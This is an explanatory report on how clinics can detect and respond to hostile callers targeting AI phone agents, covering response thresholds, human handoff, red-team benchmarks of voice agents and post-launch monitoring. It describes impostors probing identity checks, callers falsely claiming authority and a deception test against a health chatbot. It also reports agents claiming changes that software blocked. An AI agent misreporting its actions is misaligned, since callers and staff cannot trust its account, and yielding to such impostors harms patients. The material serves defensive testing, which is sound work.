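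Whether 92.210 covers a caller detector depends on what the detector does. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule's definition covers tools that support clinical decisions affecting patient care, including paper flowcharts used for triage. These tools may assess a patient's health or determine eligibility for certain care. Fierce Healthcare notes that HHS narrowed the definition from its original proposal. A detector arguably falls within the definition if it decides whether a refill goes ahead or whether a patient with symptoms reaches a nurse, but probably doesn't if it only protects password resets.

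Even where 92.210 applies, its duty to identify and reduce risk may not cover the errors described above, because that duty depends on a tool having inputs that measure traits such as disability. A detector that reads only transcripts may have no such input, yet still flag stroke patients more often because the speech recogniser transcribes them wrongly. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs. The 2024 rule also has separate sections on access for people with limited English, effective communication with disabled people and reasonable modifications (Federal Register, 2024). A clinic would be unwise to assume that calling its detector a security tool removes these duties.

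### The case for flagging more callers

The patient whose records an impostor obtains is also honest, and she may suffer far more than a caller who has to wait for a receptionist. If the agent tells a violent former husband when a woman will be at the clinic, the clinic cannot undo the disclosure. For requests like this, it may be reasonable to inconvenience many honest callers to stop one hostile caller.

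Pindrop's *The 2026 AI Threat Landscape in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the danger is also growing. It reports that a major US healthcare provider had observed more than 15,000 fraudulent bot calls since summer 2025, accounting for over half of all fraud in its systems. The bots tested the phone menus to collect or confirm personal details, and Pindrop puts the value of the accounts at risk at more than $40 million. The number of fraudulent calls is evidence of attacks at scale, but the report doesn't give the provider's total number of calls, so readers can't work out what share of callers are hostile.

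This is a good argument for protecting disclosures and changes to records, but a weaker one for judging every caller's intent more harshly. A code sent to the phone number already on file stops many impostors, and most honest patients can pass the check without anyone suspecting them. In Pindrop's own example, HealthEquity, which manages health savings accounts, reported that phone fraud fell by more than 90% after it strengthened identity verification.

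Trying to recognise the bots themselves is less promising. Pindrop says their calls are increasingly hard to detect and that the bots interact at close to human speed. Some of the bots' commands resembled programming, but a clinic that looked for signs of automation would need an exception for patients who speak through a text-to-speech device.

### Remedies compared

Using separate thresholds for different actions is the most direct way to reduce false flags, since a clinic can set each one according to how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 callers ask to redirect a prescription or change contact details, and 40 of the 50 hostile callers are among them. If the detector runs only on those 500 calls, with the same 90% catch rate and 2% false positive rate, it flags 36 hostile callers and about nine honest ones. That is far better than the 45 hostile and 199 honest callers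 it flags when it runs on every call. However, the detector never examines the other ten hostile callers, so the clinic needs fixed rules to protect appointment times and other data.

Auditing errors by group can reveal problems that don't show up in the overall rate, though it doesn't reduce false flags by itself. If relatives make 10% of honest calls and the detector wrongly flags 11% of those calls but only 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is 2%. Jayaraman and colleagues include demographic bias testing among their safeguards for agents. For a patient line, useful groups would include relatives, older patients, people who need an interpreter and those with a recorded speech or hearing impairment. Small clinics may need to combine several months of data, because in a group with 200 honest calls, the difference between a 2% and a 4% false positive rate is only four flags,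 which could easily be due to chance.

Expiry dates on flags limit how long a mistake can affect a patient. If each honest call has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a patient who calls once a month has a 22% chance of at least one false flag in a year and a 70% chance over five years. If the clinic never deleted flags, most of its frequent callers would eventually have one, and the flag would mainly identify people who are ill often. With a 30-day limit, about 2% of monthly callers would have a false flag at any time.

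The right period depends on how quickly impostors tend to try again, so 30 days is only an example. The clinic should delete a flag sooner if staff find it was wrong. It can keep a copy without the patient's name for audits. Events such as failed identity checks can stay in the security log longer because they are not guesses about the caller's motives.

Keeping intent labels out of the medical record is easy and weakens security only slightly. Staff who investigate misuse can use the security log, and clinicians still get the agent's factual note of the call. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation* cites guidance from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse that recommends avoiding stigmatising phrases in healthcare. Leaving the labels out stops a flag from a two-minute phone call from affecting how a doctor treats the patient's pain years later, although it doesn't prevent false flags.

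## What the agent does after a flag

How much a false flag harms a patient depends on what the agent does next. Asking her another question takes a few seconds, but hanging up on her may leave her without tablets. The agent therefore needs responses of different strengths and a rule for choosing between them.

### Clarifying questions and deflection

The mildest response is a clarifying question. When the Mill Road caller asks for a different pharmacy, the agent might say, "Which pharmacy would you like, and is that for this prescription only?" The software holds the tool call until she answers. This catches speech recognition errors and misunderstandings with almost no inconvenience to an honest caller, but it stops few impostors, because anyone with a prepared story can answer. The question shouldn't contain anything from the record, because asking "Do you mean instead of Station Road?"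 would reveal to an impostor where the patient usually collects her medicine.

Deflection is a neutral reply that declines the request and returns to the agent's task, for example:

> "I can't help with that on this line. I can help with an appointment or a refill, or take a message for our staff."

When the agent deflects a request, it makes no tool call, and the software logs the request and keeps the session score. The agent declines every such request with the same sentence so that callers can't learn which words triggered the refusal. Deflection suits requests for poems, political opinions, the agent's instructions or a particular drug. It may deny an honest patient an answer she needs, so the sample reply offers to take a message. Deflection fails when a caller keeps rewording the request until the model complies, so the software should count the attempts and move to a stronger response.

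Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to different kinds of refusal in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 participants questions to ask a chatbot, told them to imagine an innocent or harmful motive for each, and collected ratings of 3,840 replies. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings.

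A clinic shouldn't copy that style of reply exactly. The study's replies were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing, so a patient asking about a dose might mistake one for a complete answer. It is safer to state the limit openly and then offer something useful. Participants also preferred full answers even when their imagined motive was harmful, so a clinic can't use caller satisfaction to judge whether a refusal was right.

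### Another identity check

For a stronger check, the agent can send a code to the phone number that was on file before the call. It tells the caller, "Before I change where a prescription goes, I need to send you a code." The software holds the change until the caller enters the code correctly. This stops an impostor who knows the patient's details but doesn't have her phone, though not a husband who can read her messages. The check takes most honest callers about a minute, but a patient who has lost her old phone can't pass it.

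If the caller fails, the agent can give this fixed reply:

> "I couldn't complete the identity check, so I can't discuss or change any record on this call. I can still answer general questions or connect you with our staff."

The reply doesn't identify the wrong answer, and "any record" avoids confirming that the clinic has a patient by that name.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on the billing line of a fictional electricity company. After a failed check, the verification tool returns only the number of attempts left, and after three failures it locks. Account tools don't work until the caller passes, but a transfer to a human stays available. In 99.0% of graded calls, the agents disclosed nothing and used no account tool before verification.

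That is far better than the 33–39% pass rates in the bank scenarios where callers probed for leaks, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the electricity company's callers were simulated customers with ordinary requests, and none was trying to get past the check. The result still supports keeping the correct details away from the model until the caller has passed. The researchers also instructed the agents not to guess which answer was wrong.

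Telling callers how many attempts they have left helps honest callers, but it can reveal information if the clinic counts failures on each record across calls. A caller who hears "one attempt left" after a first mistake learns that someone else has recently tried to open the same record. The software would also have to count down for names that aren't in the system, or the difference would show who is a patient. It is simpler not to announce the number.

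### Restriction and limited permissions

Restriction means removing the agent's access to some actions or data for the rest of the call. The Mill Road caller might hear, "I can send this refill to your usual pharmacy. Our staff will need to confirm a new one." The software disables changes to the pharmacy, phone number and password, using the same kind of access lock that protects records, but leaves appointments and general information available. Even if the caller persuades the model to redirect the prescription, the software blocks the change.

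Restriction delays an honest caller, which matters little for a routine refill but a great deal if her tablets run out tonight. It can fail if it covers too few functions, or if the caller can remove it by hanging up and redialling. The agent may also tell her that it has made a change the software blocked, and she may believe it because she can't see what happened in the system. In the electricity company tests, 54.2% of the 2,072 calls that the simulated callers considered successful failed the benchmark's checks. The agent should therefore confirm a change only after the tool has returned a success result.

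Some limits should apply before any flag. In November 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, issued a note on the voice platform Retell AI. In the note, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, Kriplani (2025) warns that the platform's agents have excessive permissions. She advises developers to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for high-risk or high-volume tasks.

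She describes attackers using the platform to place large numbers of fake calls, which is a different danger from the one a clinic faces. Her advice still applies because it reduces the damage an agent can do, whoever is manipulating it. On a patient line, high-risk tasks would include redirecting a prescription to a new address, and a high-volume task might be booking ten appointments in one call. A clinic that requires approval for these tasks doesn't depend on its detector to catch every bad actor.

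### Escalation and ending the call

Escalation means handing the call to a human. The caller hears that a member of staff will take over, and the software passes on a summary while keeping any restriction in place. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, gives an example in which a live transfer, a support ticket or a promise that a human will make contact counts as escalation, but giving out a phone number doesn't. By that standard, the bank's agent Riley doesn't escalate when it refers an unverified caller to a published number.

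A human can consult a colleague, call the patient back and handle circumstances that the agent's rules don't cover. However, sending a case to a human makes honest callers wait and takes up staff time, which can be hard to predict. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* tested supervised language models on 200 clinical scenarios. In one configuration, the system built on Qwen 7B sent 48.5% of the scenarios to a human, while the one built on Llama 8B sent none and blocked 34.5%. A clinic that changes its model may therefore also change its staff's workload.

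Even without flags, staff will take many calls. Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, describe a practice that receives 400–500 calls a day and lets callers ask for a human at any time. After reviewing 837 calls, they estimated that 35–50% would need a human even with a fully integrated agent, or about 160 to 225 of 450 daily calls. A detector with the 90% catch rate and 2% false positive rate used earlier would flag about 11 of those 450. The estimate of calls needing a human is rough because the authors studied their own practice without a control group, and the reported call volume is hard to reconcile with the platform's log of about 64 encounters a day.

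The strongest response is to end the call. The agent might say, "I'm ending this call now. For an emergency, call 911. For anything else, please contact our front desk." The software then closes the session and records the reason. This stops persistent abuse or an automated caller stuck in a loop, although a hostile caller can redial. If the flag is wrong, an honest patient loses access to the clinic, perhaps while she is ill.

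Ending the call also adds little protection if the agent is already blocked from disclosing information or making changes. A receptionist who hangs up frees the line for another patient, but software that answers many calls at once has less need to free a line.

### A rule for choosing

Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. At some probability of infection, the benefit of antibiotics equals the harm, and above that probability the doctor should treat. Pauker and Kassirer turned this idea into a formula known as the threshold model.

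*The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation by giving a value to each of four outcomes: treating a sick patient, treating a healthy one, and leaving either untreated. For a patient line, the outcomes are responding to a hostile caller, responding to an honest one, and doing nothing in either case. Let b be the benefit of responding to a hostile caller instead of doing nothing, c the cost of responding to an honest one, and p the probability that the caller is hostile. The response is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

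p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c, and therefore:

p > c / (b + c)

Both b and c must use the same scale, but it needn't be money. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that costs can be medical, monetary, psychosocial or the loss of another opportunity. In the table, b is 20 and the costs are illustrative.

| Response | Cost to an honest caller | Worthwhile above |
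|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Deflection | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Extra identity check | 1 | 4.8% |
| Restriction | 3 | 13% |
| Escalation | 5 | 20% |
| Ending the call | 50 | 71% |

After the Mill Road caller's third attempt at the date of birth, the probability that she is hostile is 1.5%, so the agent should at most ask a clarifying question. Her request to change the phone number raises the estimate to 5.7%, which justifies an extra check, so the agent should send the code to the old number before it saves the new one. If it skips this check and she then asks for a new pharmacy, the estimate reaches 23%. Restriction and escalation are worthwhile too at that point, but ending the call is far from justified.

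The table compares each response only with doing nothing. A stronger response is better than a weaker one only if it stops enough additional harm to justify its higher cost. Suppose the extra check (the code) has a benefit of only 12, because some thieves also control the patient's phone, while escalation has the full 20. Escalation then adds 8 to the benefit and 4 to the cost, so it is the better choice only when the probability is above 4/(8 + 4), or 33%. At 23%, the agent should try the code first.

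How strongly a failed code suggests theft depends on how often honest callers fail too. If 95% of thieves and 10% of honest callers fail, a failure raises the probability that the caller is a thief from 23% to 74%. But this caller has just said that her phone number is out of date. If half of the honest callers in that position can't receive the code, the probability rises only to 36%, which is enough to escalate the call but not to end it. An agent that used the failure rate for all patients would hang up on many people who had only changed their number.

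Both b and c vary from person to person. If the agent might tell a violent former husband when a woman will be at the clinic, b could be 200, and a check with c = 1 is worthwhile once the probability that the caller is hostile exceeds 0.5%. That is roughly the share of hostile callers assumed at the start of the call, so the agent should check everyone who asks for an appointment time. If restriction would leave a patient without pain medication overnight, c might be 30 instead of 3. With b at 20, this raises the threshold for restriction from 13% to 60%, and a quick transfer to a pharmacist is a better choice.

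### Handing over early

The best evidence on the timing of a handoff comes from online shopping. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Some workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard questions, and took over when the software prompted them or when they judged it necessary. The researchers then matched 11,069 chats started by the agent to similar chats handled entirely by humans.

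| Why a human took over | Chat length | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the agent's ability | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected an upset customer | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |

Workers who took over from the agent after the software had detected an upset customer replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as beyond repair. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of a late handoff, because the chats in the second row all involved customers who had become upset, while many of the matched customers probably hadn't.

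A wrongly flagged patient could easily end up in the same position. If the agent deflects her four times before transferring her, she will be angry when she reaches the receptionist, and her anger may look like further evidence against her. A clinic could sensibly start with a limit of two failed attempts to resolve a request. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) likewise recommends that the system start the handoff itself, before a frustrated user has to keep asking for a person.

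### What the human receives

According to Boyle, Health Note's agent hands over a summary, the patient's aim, the information collected and the actions attempted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding the original request word for word, the reason for the escalation with its supporting evidence, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. After a flag, the reason matters most, because without it the receptionist may complete the change that the agent stopped.

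The wording of the reason can easily prejudge the patient. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two AI agents received a suspicious email, identified it as manipulation and refused to comply. Neither seriously considered that the claim in it might be true. If a patient-facing agent passes on a verdict like that, a receptionist who has heard nothing yet may treat an honest caller as a criminal. A better note sticks to events and to the check that is still outstanding:

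> "The caller asked to send her refill to the Mill Road pharmacy. She gave the correct date of birth on her third attempt, then asked to change her phone number but couldn't enter the code sent to the old one. She could be the patient with a new phone, or someone else. The record is unchanged. I suggest verifying her identity another way before changing the pharmacy or phone number."

The note omits the 36% estimate because a receptionist might read it as a finding about this woman. The warning is still clear enough to keep the receptionist from skipping the check.

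A good note doesn't help if nobody reads it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce pass the conversation history or a summary to the human who takes over, but points out that none of these examples establishes whether the human has understood what was passed on. For a flagged call, the clinic could make the outstanding check a required step in the staff software, so that a receptionist in a hurry can't redirect the prescription without completing it.

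The agent should also give the caller a reason for the transfer, as *Agentic Metacognition* recommends, but it shouldn't explain which events raised the score. It could say, "Our staff need to confirm a change of pharmacy." This is honest, doesn't accuse her of anything and gives an impostor very little information.

### When nobody is available

The agent needs a default action for nights and times when every line is busy. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes an agent that asks a human a question with fixed answers and applies a preset default if nobody replies in time. For a flagged request, the default should leave the record unchanged, including the old pharmacy and phone number. The agent should also open a ticket and tell the caller when to expect a reply. If the caller may run out of an essential medicine before then, the agent should contact the on-call clinician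 or pharmacist.

Staff should call back on the number that was on file before the call. That number can still be unsafe if the patient shares the phone with a violent partner, so a voicemail should ask the patient to call the clinic and should not mention the appointment or the drug.

Published evaluations rarely cover these details. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 sources on AI tools for people who have experienced violence. None reported a pilot within a working service that documented how the tool handed people over to a human. This gap is worrying because these users especially need a reliable handoff, though the review doesn't cover ordinary appointment or refill lines.

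### Callers who want a human

Some callers may want the agent to escalate because they expect a human to be easier to persuade. In Meyer and colleagues' bank tests, voice agents refused almost every caller who falsely claimed authority, so such a caller has a reason to try a receptionist next. Getting a transfer may not be hard. In the electricity company tests, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones, although no task required a transfer. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the whole difference.

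Attackers have already tricked staff at health organisations by phone. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from a cybersecurity centre within HHS, describes callers who posed as finance employees. They had correct identity details, including the last four digits of a social security number, and claimed their phone was broken. Help desk staff registered a new device for them, and the attackers used that access to divert payments. Health-ISAC's *Social Engineering Tactics Targeting Healthcare & Public Health Entities and Providers* passed on a joint warning from the FBI and HHS about a similar campaign in June 2024.

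These attacks targeted IT help desks, not patient lines, and the HC3 alert gives no number of incidents. But the method would easily transfer to patient lines. The Mill Road caller closely resembles a caller who has the right personal details and a story about a lost phone, and a receptionist who wants to help is a natural target.

HC3 suggests calling the employee back at the phone number on record, and warns that an attacker may claim to be too busy to take the call. It also suggests contacting the employee's supervisor, and reports that some hospitals make employees come to the help desk in person. A clinic can use the same callback for patients and have a second staff member, instead of a supervisor, approve high-risk changes. In-person visits suit patients less well because many are ill or live far away, and the new HHS rule restricts requiring them for record requests.

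The clinic should apply the agent's restrictions to staff as well, so that someone who reaches a receptionist still has to pass the missing check. Making humans harder to reach would be a poor defence, since it would mainly hurt honest patients whom the agent can't help. Jayaraman and colleagues recommend red-teaming escalation triggers, which means having testers try to set them off or avoid them.

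### The emergency rule

The urgency check described earlier keeps running after a flag so that a caller who reports danger still gets the emergency route, even if the agent was about to end the call.

The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. If ignoring a real emergency does 10,000 units of harm and refusing a prankster saves nurse time worth 5 units, the agent can justify ignoring the report only when the probability of a hoax exceeds 10,000/10,005, or 99.95%. No detector described so far comes close to that certainty, and even certainty that a caller is hostile would not rule out a real emergency such as chest pain.

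The emergency route's fixed procedure also keeps the model from improvising a reply. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two psychotherapists acted out 12 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts and substance use with an agent based on GPT-4o. Raters found problematic responses in 29% of the conversations and highly critical ones in 12.5%. The pilot was small, and newer models that have since replaced GPT-4o may do better, but the agent shouldn't rely on that in an emergency.

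Any restriction on records stays in place during the emergency call. The nurse can ask about symptoms and medicines, and send help, without reading out the patient's address or diagnosis. If a caller fakes chest pain to get past the agent, the nurse can help with the reported symptoms but won't redirect a prescription.

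## How detectors are tested and monitored

The rule for choosing a response works only if the clinic knows how many hostile callers its detector catches and how many honest ones it flags. To measure both, the clinic needs test calls whose purpose it already knows.

### Matching each hostile call with an honest one

A good test set pairs each hostile call with an honest one on the same subject and of the same length. For example, in one call a former husband tries three different addresses and then asks whether an appointment is still on Thursday. In the honest call, the patient repeats her new address three times, not realising that the clinic still has the old one, and then asks the same question. A detector can separate them only by noticing that the former husband's answers change. Some pairs differ only in whether the patient has consented to the disclosure. For those, the test must also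 supply the consent record, because the words of the call don't show whether she consented.

Mishra and colleagues found that counting turns alone identifies every attack in the public dataset CoSafe, because hostile conversations have three user turns and harmless ones have one. Before testing a real detector, a clinic should try similarly simple programs on its own test set, such as one that uses only the length of the call and another that uses only the first message. If the paired hostile and harmless conversations are well matched, neither program should do much better than guessing.

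Harmless twins need to match the attacks in subject as well as length. In the attack family whose harmless twins asked about historical figures, Mishra and colleagues' weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.159, compared with 0.985 and 1.000 in the other two families. The overall AUROC of 0.598 doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to report results separately for each kind of misuse.

A detector can also memorise wording. In the first version of the same data, one user message appeared 200 times. The researchers split the data by conversation, so the same sentences could appear in both the training and test sets. This helps explain CRA-Net's lower AUROC on the reworded version. A clinic can reduce this problem by keeping all versions of a scenario, along with the matching honest conversations, in the same set.

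### Simulated callers and their mistakes

Real hostile calls are too rare to fill a test set, so developers use simulated callers like those in VAmoS Bench and usually have a second model grade the calls.

*MATRIX* (2025) used simulated patients to test five agents in 2,100 conversations covering 14 kinds of hazard. Its best automatic grader caught 99.9% of hazards and had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that about 8% of the alarms were false. The test covered clinical safety, and a caller's attempt at deception may be harder for a model to grade.

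Simulated callers also make mistakes. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (September 2026), Meyer and colleagues tested fourteen voice systems on 100 tasks for the electricity company's billing line, running each task three times. The callers were calm or angry and made two to four requests per call. Some spoke over street noise, café chatter or a television. The best system completed 44.7% of its calls and the worst 17.3%. The best result in the first VAmoS Bench was 71%, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and systems.

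Television reduced the average completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%, partly because agents answered the broadcast. Patients at home often have a television on, so a clinic's test should include one.

Meyer and colleagues discarded 305 of the 4,200 calls because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions, for example by skipping a request or hanging up while the agent looked something up. They removed these calls whether the agent had passed or failed, which is the right approach because removing only the failures would have inflated the agents' pass rate. Similar errors could distort a security test. A simulated thief might give up after one refusal, making the agent look safer than it is, or announce its plan, making the detector look better than it is.

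The simulated caller also often misjudges whether a call succeeded. Of the calls it rated successful, 54.2% failed the benchmark's checks. In a security test, a simulated thief might report a pharmacy change that never happened, or miss that a casual "yes, Thursday" disclosed an appointment.

The grading model also needs checking. In a trial run, it agreed with a rule-based grader on 99.1% of 744 individual checks but on only 85 of 88 whole calls, since a single disagreement can change the result of a call. In the main run, an audit of 72 calls found no wrong verdicts, while a search through 116 suspicious calls found 44 wrong verdicts. Searching suspicious calls finds errors quickly but can't measure how common they are.

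The identity check can distort the results. The electricity company's software accepted names that sounded alike, and 1,027 calls passed verification only because of this. But it rejected "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ. A clinic should include names that nearly match in its tests, from both impostors and real patients.

### What a small test can prove

Suppose an agent resists all 33 simulated impostors in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

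p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 33 calls, p is about 9%. An agent that leaks data to one impostor in twelve could therefore still pass by luck.

| Calls without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that fewer than one impostor in 1,000 succeeds takes about 3,000 impostor calls if none succeeds, or about 4,700 if one does. These calls can be simulated. The three leading systems in *VAmoS Part Deux* cost about $0.20 a call, so 3,000 simulated calls would cost about $600 for the agent's side, excluding telephony and hosting. A practice that gets 300 calls a day, 0.5% of them hostile, would need about five and a half years to receive 3,000 real hostile calls.

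The formula assumes that the calls are independent, but benchmark calls often aren't. In the first VAmoS Bench, for example, each agent received only three of the 33 calls from a caller posing as a branch manager, and three passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

Even 3,000 repetitions of one scenario would show only how the agent handles that scenario. A real attacker can keep changing the approach until something works and then repeat it, so a test needs many different scenarios. Each scenario also needs to be repeated, because results can vary between attempts. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the median system had at least one pass and one failure on 45 of the 100 tasks, partly because the background noise changed between attempts.

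Honest calls are easier to collect than hostile ones, but a small sample still leaves the false positive rate uncertain. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 honest calls, its true false positive rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. If it also catches 90% of hostile callers, and 0.5% of all callers are hostile, then anywhere from 13% to 26% of the callers it flags could be hostile.

### Monitoring after launch

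Callers and software change after launch, so the clinic has to keep measuring how well the detector works. A white paper from Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, recommends that health systems define who is responsible for an AI tool's risks throughout its life and monitor its performance, fairness and usability.

Staff can review flagged calls to see how many flags were wrong, but they also have to check unflagged calls for hostile callers the detector missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 callers, five of the 9,756 unflagged callers were hostile. A random sample of 300 unflagged calls has only about a 14% chance of including any of the five.

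The clinic should therefore also review calls in which the detector is more likely to have missed a bad actor, such as calls that scored just under the threshold, calls in which someone changed a phone number before redirecting a refill, and calls that led to a complaint. It can also place simulated hostile calls on the live line, aimed at a dummy patient record, and count how many the detector catches.

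Reviewers need a full log of each call. The Coalition for Health AI's voluntary *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends measuring the share of sessions that have a complete trace, including tool calls, escalations and timestamps. Digital Health's *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (2026), an opinion article about AI note-taking for clinicians, suggests labelling every AI output with what generated it, when, and from what source. On a patient phone line, these labels would let staff find every note written by a faulty version of the agent.

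CHAI also advises sorting escalations into those that policy requires, those prompted by safety or uncertainty, and those where a human takes over a task the agent should have managed. Only the last group counts as failure. The total can be misleading on its own. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Polaris escalated 3.4% of connected calls in June 2025 and 0.77% in August. They also report fewer errors, which suggests that the agent had been transferring too many callers. Without the error data, the same drop could mean that the agent had started to miss people who needed a human.

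One of CHAI's fairness measures compares the share of positive decisions that are correct in each group. For a detector, this is the share of flagged callers who are really hostile. It can be similar across groups even when the detector wrongly flags honest callers in one group far more often. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile callers in every group but wrongly flags 11% of honest relatives and 1% of other honest callers. If 5% of callers who claim to be relatives are hostile, compared with 0.5% of the rest, about 30% of flags are correct in both groups. The clinic should therefore compare false positive rates as well.

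After any change to the model, its instructions or the speech software, the clinic should run the whole test set again. CHAI recommends regression tests for each decision in the workflow, including identity verification. These tests show whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testing the language model alone is not enough. Six of the systems in *VAmoS Part Deux* used the same small model, gpt-4.1-mini, yet their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%.

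Thresholds also need to be reset when a detector is retrained. When Mishra and colleagues retrained CRA-Net on the reworded conversations, the threshold for catching 90% of attacks fell from 0.993 to 0.643. At the old threshold, the retrained version would have missed every attack that scored between those two values.

Outsiders may find a flaw before the clinic does, and they need a better way to report it than the support desk that closed Mindgard's ticket about Doctronic's chatbot. A reporting channel needs a published address, a named person who reads the reports and a deadline for replying. That person should be able to switch off a function, such as pharmacy changes, during an investigation. Each report should stay open until someone has repeated the test that revealed the flaw, and the clinic can then add that test to its regular set.

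### What the consensus preprint asks for

Jayaraman and colleagues worked from five example uses of AI agents and grouped the risks and safeguards into four levels.

| Level | What the framework covers |
|---|---|
| Agent | Transcript checking, answers based on reliable knowledge, mandatory conversation checklists, bias testing, red-teamed escalation triggers |
| Data | Secure identity verification, high-quality data, compatible standards, governance |
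| Patient | Equitable access, suitability of the agent for the patient, clear routes to a human |
| Clinician | Prioritised alerts, defined liability, outputs that fit the workflow, authority to overrule the agent |

The framework also calls for continuous evaluation and a careful balance between precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of flagged callers who are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile callers the detector flags. Lowering the detector's threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

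The list is a sensible starting point for a clinic, but the preprint, submitted in June 2026, has not passed peer review, and agreement among experts doesn't show that the safeguards work. The framework specifies red-teaming for escalation triggers. A clinic would benefit from red-teaming the identity check too, since that is where the agents in the first VAmoS Bench leaked most.

### Company claims and outside checks

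Hippocratic AI has published the largest test. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, 6,527 US clinicians assessed 306,965 test interactions over four versions of Polaris. The clinicians flagged safety concerns, the company's nurses reviewed them, and physicians decided the difficult cases. The rate of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%, and the company now reports 99.9% for Polaris 4. An error that the clinician on the call didn't notice would probably have counted as correct advice, because the later reviews dealt with flagged concerns.

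The company reports a rate of 0.00% for advice that risked severe harm. The margin of error on the 99.58% figure implies roughly 64,000 test calls for that version. Even if none of them contained such advice, the true rate could be as high as one in 21,000, or about 470 in 10 million calls.

The main limitation for bad-actor detection is that the clinicians behaved as real patients would. They gave feedback on identity verification, but the paper reports no test with hostile callers in its safety evaluation. All of the researchers work at Hippocratic AI, and what they call external validation consists of case studies from the company's own deployments. The other studies listed in Hippocratic AI's *Polaris Safety Constellation Architecture* cover subjects such as nursing education, emotional support and cancer screening, but not misuse by callers.

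Another supplier, Infinitus, says in *Safety-first AI built for healthcare* that it compares the data its agents collect with human reviewers' results and investigates any category with accuracy below 99%. Its *Clinical evidence* describes an analysis of the company's own calls about health risks, cholesterol and depression. A clinic can't tell from either how the agents would treat an impostor.

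In *Beyond Engagement*, an independent, peer-reviewed assessment of eight mental health tools, Garcia Santa Cruz, Vega and colleagues found that the most popular tools often lacked basic safeguards, so wide use is weak evidence of safety.

Mindgard used deception against a health chatbot, and Meyer and colleagues tested other companies' voice systems, but both groups work for companies that sell testing. None of these outside tests measured how well a working patient line detects hostile callers.

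### Rules and official guidance

CHAI gives the most specific advice on adversarial testing of health agents. It recommends using red-teaming before launch and transcript reviews afterwards to measure how often an agent breaks its output rules, for instance by disclosing sensitive data or its own instructions. For phone scheduling, CHAI's *Agentic AI* stresses reliable identity verification, equitable speech recognition across accents and clear escalation triggers. The guidance is voluntary and sets few pass marks. CHAI tells organisations to calibrate their thresholds to a local baseline.

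Some binding rules cover part of the problem. HIPAA's Security Rule has long required clinics to evaluate their security periodically and after operational changes, which arguably include introducing a phone agent. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to do adversarial testing, but this requirement applies to the underlying model and doesn't cover a clinic's own identity check or refill tool.

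Digital Health argues that neither the AI Act nor the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST thoroughly addresses how these risks arise in clinical work. A clinic can partly fill this gap by specifying in its supplier contract the kinds of misuse to test, the number of calls, access to the full results and retesting after every update.
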